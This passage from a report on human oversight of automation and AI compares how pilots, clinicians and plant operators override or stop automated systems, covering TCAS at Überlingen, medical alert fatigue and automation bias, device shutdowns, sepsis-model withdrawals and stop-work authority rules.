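Either TCAS or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had relied on the same one. If both had followed TCAS, they would have separated vertically. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended as the controller wanted, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller, so a rule that let each crew use its own judgement could still have led two sensible crews to collide.

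That rule favours TCAS for good reasons. TCAS issues an advisory only when the controller's separation has already failed or is about to. It uses signals from the aircraft, so it does not depend on the controller's equipment, and it coordinates with the other aircraft. There is also too little time for discussion. A pilot who asks the controller to settle the conflict may use up half of the 35 seconds, and the controller may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory.

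The Tupolev's manual gave priority to air traffic control, while DHL's gave priority to TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but elsewhere told pilots to follow it even against a controller's instructions. Seventeen months earlier, conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS had nearly caused a collision in Japan. The controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other aircraft descended as its own advisory required. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's abrupt dive seriously injured nine people.

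### When overriding is the more dangerous act

According to FlightGlobal, the German investigators asked ICAO to require that pilots follow a resolution advisory regardless of air traffic control instructions and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO strengthened its procedures along these lines from November 2003. Pilots may still disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, so the captain keeps final authority but can no longer use it just because they prefer the controller's plan.

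Pilots can use their freedom from ordinary rules to follow a machine's advisory. The investigators accept, in an earlier passage of their report quoted by FlightGlobal, that a crew following an advisory may have to depart from a controller's altitude instruction or from right-of-way rules.

Designers also made TCAS easier to follow. Pilots had sometimes responded to the instruction "adjust vertical speed" by moving in the wrong direction, so version 7.1, published in 2008, replaced it with "level off". The new version could also reverse an advisory in more situations when the aircraft were still converging.

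TCAS deserved more deference than MCAS for reasons an AI deployer can check. MCAS acted on one sensor, while TCAS compares information from both aircraft. TCAS also has a narrow task, and the other aircraft's crew relies on the pilots following its advice. An AI system without these features does not deserve the same priority just because it is usually accurate.

Suppose two chlorination stations feed the same water main, and their controllers coordinate so that one raises its dose when the other lowers its own. A technician at the first station sees the dose rising and cuts it by hand while the second controller is still reducing its dose. The town may then receive too little chlorine, even though the cut looked cautious from the control room. The utility could forbid single-station overrides during coordinated changes and give technicians a way to stop both controllers together. The Überlingen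 crews had learned conflicting priority rules, so the utility would have to put the same rule in the provider's instructions, its own procedures and its training.

### Limits on what a pilot can command

Aircraft can also limit the pilot through envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. On Airbus aircraft since the A320, in normal operation, a pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back gets as much climb as the wings can provide without stalling. The computers also prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees. Boeing's 777 resists such commands by making the controls heavier, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed the limits.

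A hard limit lets a pilot who has to avoid a mountain pull back at once without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. But the limit depends on accurate sensor data. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar readings. The computers rejected the correct sensor and lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew had to hold the sidestick back until they disabled the protection by switching off one of the units supplying the data.

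A protection can also stop working when pilots need it most. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The NTSB cites the French investigators' finding that the sequence of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

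The FAA has generally approved envelope protections through special conditions for individual aircraft types. In June 2026, it proposed adding frequently used approvals to its standards for airliners, according to *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026).

At the water plant, a maximum dose that applies only to the AI controller would not stop a tired technician from typing 50 instead of 5.0. Extending the limit to manual doses would prevent that mistake but could hinder the response to a contamination emergency that required extra chlorine. A limit that trained staff can lift by a separate, deliberate action would probably suit the plant better than a fixed one.

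### What makes the authority work

Pilots can use their authority well because aviation prepares and supports them. Most AI deployers have only part of that support:

| Support | Airline pilots | Overseers under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | A licence and a rating for the type of aircraft | Competence and training, but no licence or examination |
| Practice | Regular simulator sessions, commonly every six months | No required interval or simulator |
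| Fault procedures | Checklists, with the most urgent steps memorised | The provider's instructions, which may not include a checklist |
| Second person | Normally two pilots | Two people for most biometric matches |
| Reporting | Required reports, plus protected reporting of mistakes | Required reports of serious incidents, but no equivalent protected system for near misses |

A general licence for AI overseers would make little sense, because supervising a hiring tool and supervising a chlorine controller require almost entirely different skills. A rating for one specific system is more practical. A water utility could require technicians to diagnose several simulated faults and dose the water by hand before working alone.

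Simulator training is perhaps the easiest support for a deployer to copy, because it can train operators with planted faults. After Überlingen, the FAA recommended simulator sessions that recreated the conflict between TCAS and the controller. Practising that choice prepares pilots better than telling them the rule, because part of the difficulty is the pressure to obey a familiar human voice.

Checklists save time once the crew knows which one applies. The Lion Air crew who survived went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser. A deployer should therefore start its checklist with what the overseer can see, such as "dose rising, flow unchanged", rather than a diagnosis such as "sensor drift".

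A second pilot can catch the first one's mistake, but only if the first one listens. At Überlingen the copilot challenged the descent twice, the second time five seconds before the collision. The crew's roles were unclear, since the airline's documents listed the commander as pilot in command while the national aviation authority's rules indicated that it was the instructor beside him. A deployer that pairs overseers needs to decide who has the final say and whether either can stop the system alone. Where a stop causes little disruption, letting either person stop the system avoids an argument.

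Blame-free reporting lets crews learn from mistakes that caused no accident. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Pilots and controllers used this system to report early problems with TCAS. EU law also protects aviation staff who report honest mistakes, with exceptions for serious misconduct. An AI deployer could promise not to punish its overseers for a false stop made in good faith, although it cannot promise them immunity from the authorities.

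### AI in aircraft and air traffic control

European regulators are now deciding how much authority to give AI itself. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Its scheme has four broad levels, starting with Level 0 for systems that process information without any link to decisions. EASA's March 2024 concept paper divides the other three as follows:

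| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Provides information or helps with a decision | Makes the decision and carries it out |
| 2A and 2B | Cooperates or collaborates, and can act automatically | Oversees every action and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Makes decisions and acts on them | Monitors remotely and provides a safeguard |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts without supervision | Takes no part |

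At Level 2 the person remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3 the AI has full authority to make and carry out decisions, and EASA acknowledged that this transfer would require rethinking accountability. In June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the person is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

EASA also plans to keep AI out of the most critical functions at first. Aviation grades components from A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. The 2024 paper excludes AI trained on labelled examples from grades A and B, and limits AI that learns without labels to grade D. The restriction is prudent, but it offers much less protection if a manufacturer underrates a hazard by assuming that pilots will react perfectly. Boeing rated the MCAS hazard "major", which normally corresponds to grade C, where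 EASA would accept AI trained on labelled examples.

The formal rules are still proposals. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA may amend several regulations, including those on air traffic controllers' licences and air traffic services. In September 2026, the agency was still moving towards requirements for each area (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

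Article 108 of the AI Act requires EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of the Act's design requirements, including Article 14. It does not require them to take account of Article 26, which contains the duty to suspend use of a system. Airlines will therefore not have that duty for these components. Aviation regulators can already ground aircraft under their own powers.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers. This position is compatible with Level 1 but not with the automatic actions at Level 2. TCAS weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Pilots already follow its instructions over a controller's when there is no time to compare them, but they still fly the manoeuvre themselves, and TCAS uses fixed logic that engineers can examine. EASA's proposal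 partly addresses this concern by barring safety-related AI from learning while in operation.

A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals for Levels 2 and 3A before 2035, or for Level 3B before 2050. Rapid progress in AI could make the technology ready sooner, but EASA would still need evidence that people could supervise it.

The FAA has been more reluctant than EASA to describe AI as a teammate. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance, it warned against treating AI as a person and called for gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning. The roadmap contains principles and planned work, but not a binding set of levels like the one EASA is developing. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June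 2026 the two agencies agreed that their leaders would regularly review progress on flight deck automation and certification.

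## Medicine: overriding advice and stopping devices

A doctor has much the same freedom as a pilot to depart from an automated system's recommendations. But hospitals use automation in two ways. Some software only advises clinicians, for instance by warning that two drugs interact, and nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts. Other equipment acts on the patient directly, such as a pump that adjusts an insulin dose. Clinicians can override bad advice, but they may have to stop a device that is doing harm, and the patient may depend on it.

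### The duty to judge independently

A clinician who consults software still owes the patient a proper standard of care. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) explains that malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, which is not yet settled for AI. A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding information after rejecting a correct one. The safest course is to record a reason for following or rejecting the recommendation, other than that the software made it.

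This freedom can be hard to use. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a hospital tool that pushed staff to comply with its recommendation even though the patient's kidney damage called for the opposite. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI supports but does not supersede its teams' judgement.

US law gives software developers a reason to support independent judgement. Decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it passes four tests, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator, interprets in non-binding guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

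- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or recommends a decision without directing the professional's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA says software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth test, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency would generally not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. For software that qualifies, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed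 in studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing patient data.

Korea has a similar exemption for human review, but its guidelines base it on whether a person really reviews the output. The US test depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a program can stay outside device regulation even in a clinic where nobody reads its explanations.

The EU has no comparable exemption. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent assessor, must examine it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lower classes for software with limited impact, according to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026). Software whose wrong output could directly cause death or irreversible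 harm would stay in the higher classes. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, an industry position paper, objects that key terms such as "inform" and "drive" are still too open to interpretation. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

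The outcome could also decide whether a hospital has a duty to suspend a tool. The AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess the device. If the revision moved a diagnostic tool into class I, where manufacturers mostly certify their own products, hospitals would no longer have a duty under Article 26 to suspend it. The duty would remain if the tool was also on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage.

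### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Drug-safety alerts provide the longest record of people overriding software. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's computer checks the order against the patient's records and warns of problems such as an allergy or an excessive dose. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts.

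More recent figures vary just as widely. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022). *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) found an override rate of 59.6 per cent for an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reported a rate of 37 per cent for warnings that a patient's genes might make certain painkillers unsafe, ranging from 4 per cent among emergency doctors to 57 per cent among rheumatologists.

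Many overrides are correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, 29.4 to 100 per cent of overrides were judged appropriate, depending partly on the type of alert. Overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate at least 63 per cent of the time, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely. For drug interaction warnings, the range was 0 to 95 per cent, so an average would mean little.

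A doctor who overrides an alert may still have considered it. In the kidney study, doctors most often overrode alerts because they wanted to measure the blood pressure again, which is a sensible response to a surprising reading.

Inappropriate overrides can be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. Reviewers judged 338 appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. The clinics had already filtered out many unimportant alerts, so the remaining warnings were more likely to deserve attention.

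### Alert fatigue and the duty to stop

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the Saudi hospitals, every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients produced 323 alerts. At that rate, a doctor who ordered 30 drugs on a ward round would see about 97 alerts. Spending a minute on each would take more than an hour and a half, while dismissing each in two seconds would take about three minutes.

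*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reviewed 382 alerts for drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 93 per cent of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become a habit that extends to true warnings.

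Alert fatigue makes a duty to suspend harder to carry out in two ways. Staff may dismiss a message that an AI tool is malfunctioning if it appears on the same screen as dozens of trivial warnings. At Knight Capital, staff overlooked 97 e-mails for a similar reason. Alert fatigue also makes the record of overrides difficult to interpret. If the override rate rises from 70 to 90 per cent, the tool may have become worse or staff may have stopped reading the alerts. A pharmacist can review a random sample of overrides to find out which, but the software will not always have recorded why the doctor disagreed. In the Saudi data, 37.7 per cent of alerts had no documented reason.

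Making alerts harder to override does change what doctors do. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The system had three levels:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
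|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The hospital presumably kept mandatory blocks for the clearest errors, so the levels do not explain the whole difference. The stopped prescriptions also might not have harmed anyone. Still, a reminder that stops one prescription in a hundred is very weak protection, and a hospital should not count it as a safeguard when assessing a system's risk.

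A mandatory block can do harm if the rule behind it is wrong. When the Shanghai pharmacists revised the dosing rule for one nasal spray for children, flagged prescriptions for that spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. A mistaken rule could interrupt treatment just as quickly. Hospitals therefore need a way to lift a block in an emergency, preferably with a second professional who can respond at once. The Shanghai system gave pharmacists only 30 seconds to review a doctor's reasons for keeping a flagged prescription, and issued the prescription if they did not respond.

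### Following wrong advice

Overrides of drug alerts might suggest that clinicians distrust software. Experiments on diagnosis have repeatedly found the opposite problem, automation bias. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists rated the mammograms correctly:

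| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions contained far more errors than a real product's would, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so these percentages do not predict error rates in a clinic. The results still suggest that a specialist's signature on a report is weak evidence that they reached its conclusion independently.

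Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

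Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those who received some bad advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 23 percentage points.

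The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. The results do weaken the US exemption's underlying assumption that a clinician with enough time to review a recommendation will judge it independently. These doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, other reference material and no obligation to use the AI.

Automation bias may have less to do with automation than the term suggests. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. If people are vulnerable to confident advice in general, seeing the first doctor's conclusion may bias a second doctor as much as seeing the AI's. The second doctor should therefore record an opinion before seeing either.

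A missed finding is even harder to override, because the software displays nothing to disagree with. In a study also reported by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The readers apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that a hospital testing its overseers should include cases where the AI misses a disease as well as false alarms.

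Two experiments from autumn 2026 suggest that over-reliance persists with newer uses of AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken AI support during a consultation and found signs of over-reliance. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced residents were much less susceptible to automation bias, though the size of the difference is uncertain with so few participants.

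### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual reference material. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, but the median score was 76 per cent for doctors with the model and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

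The trial did not establish why doctors gained so little from a model that outperformed them. They may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that idea. The drug-alert studies provide more direct evidence that clinicians wrongly reject advice, because reviewers could examine both the warning and the patient's record. In the Saudi hospitals, drug-allergy warnings were among those that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately.

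AI can help doctors more with other tasks. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) cites a trial in which a language model improved doctors' treatment decisions, though doctors using the model did no better than the model alone.

Encouraging staff to override more or less often in general would only trade one kind of error for the other. Doctors can tell good advice from bad more easily when they can check it quickly. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image within seconds, but checking a complete diagnosis written in fluent prose requires a doctor to repeat much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests this may be one reason AI has helped more with finding abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation directly.

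### Stopping a device that is treating a patient

Designers of medical devices have to plan for what happens to the patient after a stop. The safe state varies more than it does for factory machines:

| Device | Usual way to stop it | What the stop may leave | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accelerator for radiotherapy | Interrupt the beam at the console, or cut the power with an emergency-off button | An incomplete treatment, possibly with the patient on a couch that has lost power | Resume from the recorded dose; move the couch by hand |
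| Infusion pump | Press the stop key | No supply of a drug the patient needs | A second pump or a syringe |
| Automated insulin delivery | Leave automatic mode, or suspend all insulin | Insulin already in the body, then too little later | A preset rate or injections |
| Surgical robot | Disengage the controls or press the emergency stop | Instruments still inside the patient | Release them by hand and continue with ordinary surgery |
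| Ventilator | Put it on standby or switch it off | A patient who cannot breathe unaided | A hand-squeezed bag, then another ventilator |

A linear accelerator makes its radiation with electricity, so cutting the power ends the exposure. Some other radiotherapy machines use a radioactive source, which staff cannot switch off and have to return to a shielded container. US nuclear rules (10 CFR Part 35) require an interlock that shields the source if someone opens the treatment-room door, and written emergency procedures in case the source fails to return.

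In November 1992, a radioactive source broke off inside a patient at a cancer centre in Indiana, Pennsylvania. The control console indicated that the source had returned to its container. A radiation monitor on the wall sounded an alarm, but staff believed it was faulty because it had given false alarms before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigation found that they did not check with a handheld meter and sent the patient back to her nursing home with the source still inside her. She died five days later. The staff had the means to detect the danger, but they believed the stop had worked because of alert fatigue and a misleading display. An overseer should verify a stop by measuring the hazard directly, as a water plant technician would by testing the chlorine by hand.

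A stop should also be hard to cancel by habit. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, paused treatment after certain faults but let the operator resume by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row. Operators grew used to frequent, apparently harmless pauses, as Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe in their 1993 investigation. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine gave a patient a massive overdose and paused with the unexplained message "Malfunction 54". The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, and pressed the key to proceed. The machine delivered a second massive overdose, and the patient died about five months later.

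Whether an infusion pump can be stopped safely depends on the drug. If a pump is delivering too much morphine, stopping it at once is right, but the patient may still need treatment for the drug already in the body. Noradrenaline, which supports blood pressure in intensive care, wears off within minutes, so stopping it abruptly can cause the patient's circulation to collapse. A nurse who suspects a fault in a noradrenaline pump therefore usually needs to start a replacement pump before stopping the first.

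Many infusion pumps also have limits based on a library of drugs and doses. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning but cannot exceed a hard limit without changing the program. Hard limits suit doses that no patient should ever receive, while soft limits suit unusual doses that are occasionally necessary. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found that hospitals with similar use of the library had very different rates of alerts and overrides, which suggests that these rates depend largely on how each hospital sets its limits.

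Automated insulin delivery shows why one stop button may not be enough. The system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump every few minutes. If the sensor reads too high, the system may give too much insulin. Suspending the pump prevents further doses, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, so the patient may also need sugar. If the pump then stays off, a patient with type 1 diabetes can develop a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Once the immediate overdose is under control, it is usually better to return the pump to a preset rate, which continues the treatment without the faulty automation.

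Stopping a ventilator leaves the least time to find a replacement. A nurse can keep the patient breathing with a hand-squeezed bag but can do little else meanwhile. If a hospital withdrew one ventilator model from 12 patients at once and had only four replacements, it would need eight people to squeeze bags until more machines arrived.

### Taking a device out of use

When a device may have injured a patient, the hospital normally removes it from service as soon as the patient is safe, labels it so that nobody uses it again, and preserves its settings and logs. The hospital then has to decide whom to tell.

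In the United States, 21 CFR Part 803 requires hospitals, nursing homes and certain other user facilities to report within ten working days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, including through user error. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary for hospitals, but manufacturers must report one that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

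EU device law places the main reporting duty on the manufacturer, which must report most serious incidents within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health within 10 days, and a serious threat to public health within two days. Member states must encourage health professionals to report incidents, and some, including Germany and France, require them to.

If the manufacturer finds a safety problem, it sends hospitals a field safety notice, which may tell them to return the device, install an update or continue with extra precautions. In the United States, a "recall" can also mean repairs or new instructions for a device that stays in use. Philips recalled millions of breathing devices in June 2021 because their foam could break down. It told people who depended on its ventilators, for whom stopping treatment could be more dangerous than the defect, not to stop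 without consulting their doctor.

| Rule | When the hospital's duty begins | Must it stop using the device? |
|---|---|---|
| US device reporting (Part 803) | A death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed | No |
| EU device reporting | Depends on national law | Not through the reporting rules alone |
| Safety notice or recall | When the notice arrives | Only if the notice or an authority requires it |
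| AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to consider that correct use may present a risk | Yes, from August 2028 |

The AI Act's duty can begin before the manufacturer has acted but, unlike the US rule, does not clearly cover users' mistakes. It has no exception for a patient who depends on the device, so the best way to comply while keeping patients safe is to suspend only the AI where possible. If a ventilator uses AI to adjust its pressure, the hospital could switch to a conventional mode and keep the machine running. Before buying a device, a hospital should check whether it can work without its AI, because otherwise the hospital may have to choose between breaking the law and harming a patient.

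In the US, Part 803 does not require hospitals to report harm from AI advice software that passes the FDA's four tests, because that software is not classed as a device. The FDA may therefore receive the fewest reports about this software, even though it relies most on clinicians' judgement there.

### Hospitals that switched off AI tools

The best-documented withdrawals of clinical AI involve software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, it alerted on nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those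 patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

Epic had reported much better accuracy, partly because its evaluation counted predictions made after a clinician had intervened. Doctors at the bedside could not have discovered this because each saw only a few alerts at a time. The hospital needed someone to compare thousands of alerts with the patients' outcomes.

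The clinical AI committee at Michigan's hospital had already switched the model off in April 2020. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the first wave of Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the model began producing spurious alerts. The shutdown was close to what Article 26 would require, since the hospital acted on evidence of unreliable performance and had people with the authority to decide. Other hospitals also turned the software off because of the number of alerts, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

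Operators can also reroute or redesign alerts instead of abandoning them. Bjarnason, in *AI in healthcare*, quotes a STAT report on a health system whose model produced about 30 false alarms for every true one. The health system sent the alerts to a dedicated team instead of the bedside, and the team checked them and contacted the ward when a patient seemed to be in danger. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes another medical centre, which withdrew a general alert system that produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre's redesigned system produced 75 per cent fewer alerts.

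Switching off a tool that works well also has drawbacks. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez describes, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. A clinic that had cut its staff to match would need almost 80 per cent more reading capacity to return to the old method. It could also expect to find about 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 women screened, although the trial did not measure whether the additional detections saved lives.

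Doctors may also perform worse without AI than they did before they started using it. In four Polish clinics, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI in the three months after. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. A hospital can check for the same effect by regularly measuring how its doctors perform with the AI switched off.

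## Who may stop the system and who answers for it

A stop button may go unused because the person nearest to it expects to get into trouble for pressing it, even if the button works and the deployer has trained its staff and rehearsed the fallback.

At the water plant, stopping the chlorine controller was worthwhile for the utility once the chance of a fault passed 1.25 per cent. The technician has a different calculation to make. If *B* is the blame for a false stop and *M* the blame for a missed one, the technician is personally better off stopping only when:

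*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If managers blame technicians equally for missed and false stops, the technicians' threshold for stopping is 50 per cent, forty times the utility's. Lowering it to the utility's 1.25 per cent through blame alone would mean punishing a missed stop 79 times as severely as a false one. Most technicians also care about the people who drink the water, so few would wait for even odds. But nearly all stops close to the utility's threshold are false alarms, and if a manager demands a written justification for each one, the night shift will soon start waiting longer before stopping the system.

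Authority to stop a system means permission to act without asking anyone, protection from reprisal afterwards, and no duty to prove the danger first. A technician who needs a manager's approval may run out of time, and one who has permission but could lose a promotion over a false stop will hesitate. If the technician must first prove the danger, a dosing controller will keep dosing while they look for the cause, as Knight Capital's system kept trading while its staff looked for the fault.

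### Oil rigs, reactors and ordinary workplaces

For US offshore oil and gas installations, a federal rule (eCFR, 30 CFR 250.1930) requires each company's safety programme to give all personnel the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or refuse a task when there is imminent danger. On its face, this includes cooks as well as drillers. Imminent danger means a condition that a person could reasonably expect to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, so a worker does not have to show that an accident was about to happen.

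Under the rule, anyone who receives an instruction to stop must obey immediately, and the person in charge of the job must then ensure that the work stops in an orderly way. Only the person with "ultimate work authority", whom the company designates in advance, can allow work to resume, and that decision must be recorded in writing. A water utility could copy this by letting anyone on the shift stop the controller but allowing only a named manager to restart it.

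The offshore rule is weaker on enforcement. The regulator can penalise a company whose programme falls short, but the safety-management rules provide no remedy for a worker dismissed for stopping a job.

Nuclear regulators faced a different problem, because a reactor operator's safest action may breach the plant's licence. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), circulated by the secretary of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the Commission's draft of an emergency exception and its reasons. Licensees were "understandably reluctant" to break their licence conditions, but the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had shown why they might need to. Staff there needed to isolate tanks that could have injected nitrogen into the reactor core, but the plant's technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation.

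The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows reasonable action that departs from the licence in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect the public, and no equally protective action within the licence may be "immediately apparent". An operator under pressure therefore does not have to search every manual for a lawful alternative. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* applies the same test to newer types of plant.

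The NRC expected to disagree with some of these decisions afterwards, but under its draft the test was whether the operator had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. It also refused to require operators to get its inspectors' agreement, because that would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and the inspectors on site might not be qualified to judge. The plant telephones the NRC beforehand if there is time, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. The NRC admitted that the draft gave little guidance on which emergencies would qualify.

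Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who can approve a departure. According to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes to a more senior person if one is available, even if that person holds no operator's licence and does not consult anyone who does. This rule is a doubtful one to copy. One commissioner wanted to reserve the decision for senior operators because ordinary operators lacked training in the reasons behind the limits, and the same objection applies to a manager who has never run the reactor. A deployer would do better to give the final say to whoever best understands the system among those who can act in time.

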